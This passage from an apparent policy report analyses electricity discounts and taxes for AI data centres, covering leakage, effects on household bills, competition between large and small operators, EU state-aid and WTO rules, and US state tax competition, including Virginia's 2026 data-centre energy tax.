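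AI chips are also more versatile than Bitcoin machines, which can do little besides mining. The cryptocurrency Ethereum used general-purpose graphics chips until September 2022, when it switched to a system that needs almost no computing. The computing power on other currencies that could use the same hardware immediately rose by about 30% of what Ethereum had used. This figure is rough because the currencies' puzzles differ in difficulty. Still, regulators who restrict one use of AI chips should expect some of the chips to be moved to other uses.

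### Investment, emissions and risky activity

A discount is best at limiting the leakage of investment, because it narrows the price gap that would lead a company to invest abroad. The problem may be modest for ordinary industry, since Saussay and Sato simulated a European carbon price and found that it reduced acquisitions by only 4.8%. Bitcoin mining is an extreme case, and an AI company choosing a new site will usually care more about how soon it can get power than about the price.

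Investment can leave a country without causing emissions leakage. If a data centre moves from a coal-heavy grid to a cleaner one, global emissions may fall. Ibañez and colleagues suggest using tax breaks to attract Bitcoin miners to places with low-carbon electricity. The same could work for AI data centres, but only where there is spare clean power. Otherwise a new data centre takes hydropower from other customers, who then rely more on coal or gas. An electricity tariff on domestic data centres does not affect services supplied from abroad. A government could cover those services by requiring a certificate from every company that sells cloud services to its residents, wherever the servers are, but officials would have to verify electricity use in other countries.

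Electricity prices are least effective against risky activity, such as training a dangerous model or running a site with poor security. A developer determined to avoid inspection would give up a discount worth 3% of its costs, and the developers most willing to do so are the ones an inspector would most want to see. Partial leakage is also more serious for risky activity than for emissions. If 31% of emissions move abroad, the country's policy still achieves 69% of the intended cut, but if three out of ten reckless developers move abroad, the danger may hardly fall, because one of them could be enough to cause a disaster.

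A certificate tied to the supply of chips has a better chance, because a developer needs chips wherever it builds, and the American security conditions on exported chips applied to foreign sites. It stops working once developers can smuggle chips or buy good enough ones from a country that doesn't require the certificate. It also depends on operators being willing to declare themselves. In Kazakhstan, the electricity company and police asked a miner who had declared her mines to stop mining, while undeclared mines kept running. Operators who expect the same treatment will stay hidden.

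## Competitive distortions and who pays for the discounts

A discount may keep a data centre from moving abroad, but other customers or taxpayers may have to fund the discount. It may also favour large operators over small ones, or one region over another. Governments may outbid each other for data centres that companies would have built anyway.

### Household bills from 2015 to 2024

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres modestly lowered American household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities.

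A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centres go but has no other link to electricity prices. They chose the miles of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centres need fibre. They predicted each state's data-centre capacity from its planned mileage, then tested whether states with more predicted capacity had lower prices, adjusting for population, economic output, household electricity use and region.

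Watten and colleagues report that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowers household prices by 3.5%. Their formula actually implies a smaller fall:

1 − 2^−0.035 = 2.4%

The effect is about half as large for 2019–2024 alone. It also depends heavily on the use of highway mileage, which reflects a state's size and geography, and these could affect the cost of power in other ways. When the study instead compares each state with itself over time, without using highway mileage, the effect is close to zero. The safer conclusion is that household prices did not rise faster in states with more data centres than in other states.

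### Wholesale prices and Virginia's projection

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper, models which American power stations run in each hour with and without data centres. It estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and 15.0% in northern Virginia. About half of the extra money went to power stations that were already running and received a higher price. Kay and colleagues had put the national figure at 2–6% in a draft seven months earlier, so the estimates are still changing.

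Virginia's legislative research commission, JLARC, projected in 2024 that growing demand, mostly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, on top of inflation. It also found that, at the time, data centres were paying the full cost of serving them.

Virginia's households have so far largely avoided steep price rises. Their average electricity price rose by about 3% in the year to May 2025, compared with 6.5% nationally, according to Axios' *Virginia's electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). But that year ended just before PJM, the regional grid operator, began paying power stations much more to be available. This "capacity price" rose almost ninefold in most of the region for the year from June 2025, and by another 22% the following year, according to IEEFA's *Projected data center growth spurs PJM capacity prices*. E3's *Understanding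 the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review funded by the data-centre industry, attributes about half of the first increase to growing demand, mainly from data centres. Other causes included changes to market rules and the closure of power stations.

### The Toulouse model

*On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026, Toulouse School of Economics) explains why existing customers lose at first when a new data centre opens. Power stations take years to build, so the data centre must share the existing supply, and the price rises until other customers have cut their consumption enough to supply it. If the data centre then pays for its own new capacity, the other customers return to their old price and consumption.

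Suppose generating a kilowatt-hour costs 4 cents in fuel and 6 cents in capacity, so the price is 10 cents. The price might rise to 13 cents while power is scarce and fall back to 10 cents once a new plant opens. If a discount lets a data centre pay 8 cents, somebody else has to pay the remaining 2 cents.

The model leaves out the grid and assumes that every unit of capacity costs the same. Existing customers therefore can't gain by sharing fixed costs with the data centre, as they do in Watten and colleagues' explanation of the fall in prices. In the model, they gain only if a strong regulator bargains for part of the data centre's profit.

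### How bills can fall while wholesale prices rise

A household's price covers the grid as well as the energy, and much of the grid's cost stays the same when demand grows. Suppose customers in a region use 100 TWh a year and pay an average of 12 cents per kWh, including 4 cents for wholesale energy. Data centres then add 10 TWh:

| Situation | Total cost | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $12.0 billion | 12.0 cents |
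| Supplying them costs 8 cents per kWh | $12.8 billion | 11.6 cents |
| The same, but wholesale energy costs everyone 10% more | $13.2 billion | 12.0 cents |
| The same 10% rise, and new plants and lines add another 4 cents per kWh of new demand | $13.6 billion | 12.4 cents |

The years that Watten and colleagues studied mostly resemble the second row. Demand had been flat for a long time, many grids had spare capacity, and new power stations were fairly cheap. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the result. Northern Virginia is closer to the last two rows, and JLARC assumes many more years of growth there in its projection.

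Some of the disagreement also comes from method. Because states trade electricity, data centres can raise prices even in states that have few of them, and a comparison between states misses any increase they all share. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states, but they used highway mileage to predict data centres, and it did so too poorly for the test to show much.

Texas may show what happens when growth is much faster. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 projects announced there, which would need a total of 38.9 GW by 2030. Assuming 2023 weather, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kWh from May to October. Higher wholesale prices would cause 68% of the increase and new transmission lines the rest. If developers could build gas plants beside the data centres, the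 increase would fall to 0.92 cents. Many of the announced projects will probably never open, so these figures are better for comparing policies than for predicting bills.

### Lower bills can still include a subsidy

In the first section's example, a data centre paid a discounted £5 per MWh towards the fixed costs of a grid, and everyone else's charge fell from £10 to £9. If the data centre had paid the same charge as everyone else, that charge would have fallen to £8.33. The discount therefore saved other customers £1 per MWh if the data centre came only because of it, but cost them 67p per MWh if the data centre would have come anyway. Watten and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they had average prices, not the terms each data centre received.

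Those terms are often secret. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) recommends reviewing special contracts more strictly and requiring new data centres to buy power under tariffs. Virginia has moved in this direction. From January 2027, its largest customers must pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they contract for, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. AEP Ohio's minimum payment covers only the grid.

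### Large operators and small ones

*Les questions concurrentielles relatives à l'impact énergétique et environnemental de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), a study by France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, treats limited access to power as a possible barrier to smaller companies. An ordinary grid connection takes five to seven years on average. In 2025 the government created a faster route, which takes three to four years, for industrial sites that need 400 MW to 1 GW. A company that needs 20 MW can use this route only by renting space in one of those sites.

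Some companies told the regulator that their largest rivals might reserve more grid capacity than they need. France has tried to prevent this by requiring applicants, since 2023, to prove that they control the land, and by letting grid operators take back unused capacity. The regulator considers a general shortage of grid capacity in France hypothetical for now.

The regulator also worries about how EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's reactors, sells nuclear power. EDF has begun to sell long-term shares of the reactors' output. Data4, the first data-centre operator to buy one, gets 40 MW of capacity for 12 years and expects about 230 GWh a year, two-thirds of what 40 MW would produce at full output. Data4 shares the risk that the reactors will produce less than expected, which a small company may be unable to do for 12 years. The regulator warns EDF not to discriminate between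 buyers, refuse to supply them or shut its competitors out of the market for large customers.

Small AI companies could compete by offering models that use less energy, but customers need reliable figures to compare them. The regulator therefore wants transparent data on energy use, so that a few companies do not have a decisive information advantage.

Certification can also favour large operators, because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that an energy management certificate costs €50,000 a year in audits and staff time, whatever the size of the site. France's tax discount is worth €16.35 per MWh on consumption above 1 GWh a year:

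| Average load | Tax saved per year | Left after certification | Left per MWh used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | €1,416,000 | €1,366,000 | €15.59 |
| 1 MW | €127,000 | €77,000 | €8.78 |
| 500 kW | €55,000 | €5,000 | €1.20 |
| 300 kW | €27,000 | Loss of €23,000 | None |

The 10 MW operator is €14 per MWh better off than the 500 kW one, even if their buildings are equally efficient. This is partly because each site pays full tax on its first gigawatt-hour. The pattern is consistent with the German surcharge exemption, which smaller eligible plants claimed much less often than the largest. A simpler audit for small sites would reduce the gap without weakening the standard for large ones.

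American tax exemptions often have an explicit size threshold. According to *State Taxation of Data Centers*, by Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, a data centre in Texas must invest at least $500 million, contract for 20 MW and create 40 jobs to avoid local sales tax. Walczak argues that states shouldn't tax business equipment at all. On that view, the exemption is normal treatment and states are wrong to withhold it from smaller sites. At average American rates, the sales tax on a $1 billion data centre would be $58.3 million in the first year and $9.7 million in each later year.

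### State aid in Europe

EU law restricts discounts that favour certain companies or places. Under Article 107 of the EU treaty, a discount is state aid if it uses state resources to give selected businesses an advantage, threatens to distort competition and affects trade between member states. Governments generally need the European Commission's approval for such aid unless an exemption covers it.

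To decide whether a tax reduction is selective, the Commission and the courts identify the normal tax and ask whether comparable companies still pay it. If they do, the government must show that the logic of the tax justifies the difference. In the *Adria-Wien Pipeline* case of 2001, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian energy-tax rebate was selective because only manufacturers could claim it, even though service companies could use just as much energy. A rebate only for data centres raises the same problem because it excludes manufacturers that may use just as much energy.

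A discount that other customers fund can sometimes fall outside EU state aid rules. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that Germany's renewable surcharge under its 2012 law did not involve state resources, so the exemptions for heavy users were not state aid. Later rulings have treated money from compulsory levies as state resources, so a government can't assume that a discount funded this way will fall outside the rules.

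Selective relief can still be legal. A standing exemption allows lower energy taxes if the government chooses the beneficiaries by transparent, objective criteria and they pay at least the EU minimum. French data centres pay well above that minimum.

The Commission's Clean Industrial Deal State Aid Framework, adopted in June 2025, lets governments pay up to half of the wholesale electricity price on up to half of a company's consumption, but the price after aid must not fall below €50 per MWh. If the wholesale price is €80 per MWh, a company can receive at most €30 per MWh on half of its electricity, or €15 per MWh averaged over all of it. The company must spend at least half of the aid on investments that reduce the costs of the electricity system. The eligible industries are mainly in mining and manufacturing, so data centres would not normally qualify.

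Britain has had its own subsidy rules since leaving the EU. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a subsidy should change what the recipient does and should not normally cover costs it would have paid anyway. How much investment depends on the discount is therefore a legal question as well as an economic one. The Act also generally forbids paying a company to move existing work from one part of the United Kingdom to another, but an AI Growth Zone discount can still attract a new site.

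### International subsidy rules

The World Trade Organization's subsidy agreement applies to goods. It covers government support that benefits particular companies, industries or regions, and another country can respond with extra duties on the subsidised imports. Cloud computing is a service, so there are usually no imported goods to charge duties on. The WTO's agreement on services calls for negotiations on subsidies but sets no comparable limits.

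China's reported electricity discount for using domestic chips is different, because chips are goods. The subsidy agreement prohibits support that depends on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, even if the recipient sells services. If the reports are right, the discount looks like a clear breach. Another government would first have to prove that the discount exists, which is difficult when no province has published its terms. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, so a losing country can often block a ruling by appealing.

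### Tax competition between American states

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's state-aid rules to restrain its states. Suppose a company will build a data centre in one of two similar states, and the site will bring $100 million in tax revenue. If one state offers $20 million in relief, the other has reason to offer $25 million. They can keep raising their offers until the winner has given away almost $100 million for a data centre that the company would have built in one of the two states without any relief.

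Incentives probably attract some investment that would otherwise have gone abroad or not happened. But studies of location suggest that states also take projects from each other. Kay and colleagues cite work by Gargano and Giacoletti, who found that state incentives changed where companies put data centres without a matching increase in local technology jobs.

Donnellan (2026), in *End of tax breaks could redraw US data center map*, reports that the cost of Virginia's sales-tax exemption reached $1.6 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. Twelve states do not disclose what their incentives cost, which makes it hard for voters or neighbouring states to judge whether an offer was excessive.

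Some states began to scale back incentives in 2026. Washington State passed a law to end its exemption for replacement servers at existing data centres from July, and the governor of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on incentives for new facilities. Washington's change affects buildings that companies have already paid for, so few operators are likely to leave at once. Like Sweden's withdrawal of its tax relief, it may still make future investors more cautious. Donnellan expects withdrawing incentives to be easier for established markets such as Virginia than for states still trying to attract an industry.

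Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027. In June 2026 the legislature instead kept it and approved the country's first tax on data centres' electricity use, as Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reports. The rate is 1.1 cents per kWh, or $11 per MWh, and lawmakers expect it to raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). But Cville Right Now reports that the state will refund anything above $600 million a year to the operators, in proportion to the tax they paid. Operators reach that limit when they use about 55 TWh a year:

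$600 million ÷ $11 per MWh = 54.5 million MWh

If operators used twice as much electricity, the tax after refunds would fall to $5.50 per MWh. They would therefore pay less tax per megawatt-hour as the industry's total demand on the grid grew. The exemption is likely to be an issue again in the 2027 session, according to Cozen O'Connor Public Strategies' *Virginia Viewpoint Budget Deal Reached*.

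### The efficiency defence

A discount need not distort anything if it equals a real saving on the grid. Britain's single wholesale price does not reflect the congestion between Scotland and England. A Scottish discount equal to the constraint costs that a data centre avoids would therefore bring the price it pays closer to the cost of supplying it. Moving a data centre to Scotland for that discount would then be efficient.

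To test this, officials need to estimate the grid's costs hour by hour with and without the data centre. They must subtract the cost of any new lines and power stations it needs, and repeat the calculation as the grid changes. They also need to estimate the saving from each additional site rather than the average across all sites. If the first 500 MW site saves £30 per MWh and the second saves £20, a £25 discount for both matches the average saving but overpays the second site by £5 per MWh.

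Zhou and colleagues show how much the estimated cost of serving new demand depends on assumptions. When Texas can expand both its power stations and its transmission lines, serving another 5 GW of demand requires investment of $137 million a year in Austin and $252 million in the more remote Childress. At 90% load, the difference is about $3 per MWh, a tenth of the largest British discount. Using only 2023 weather raises the Childress figure to $730 million. If Texas adds only generation and storage, the figure is $3.15 billion, and some demand still goes unmet.

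The same 5 GW of data-centre demand raises average wholesale prices by $4.1–4.6 per MWh wherever it connects. A better location therefore saves on lines and power stations but does little to limit the rise in wholesale prices, which causes most of the increase in household bills. Even a correctly calculated locational discount could leave households paying more than before the data centre arrived.

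The defence also requires equal treatment. If Britain limits its discount to data centres in AI Growth Zones, neighbours that relieve the same congestion will still face the wrong price. A discount open to every customer that produces the saving would also be easier to defend under state-aid law, because it would not depend on the customer's industry.
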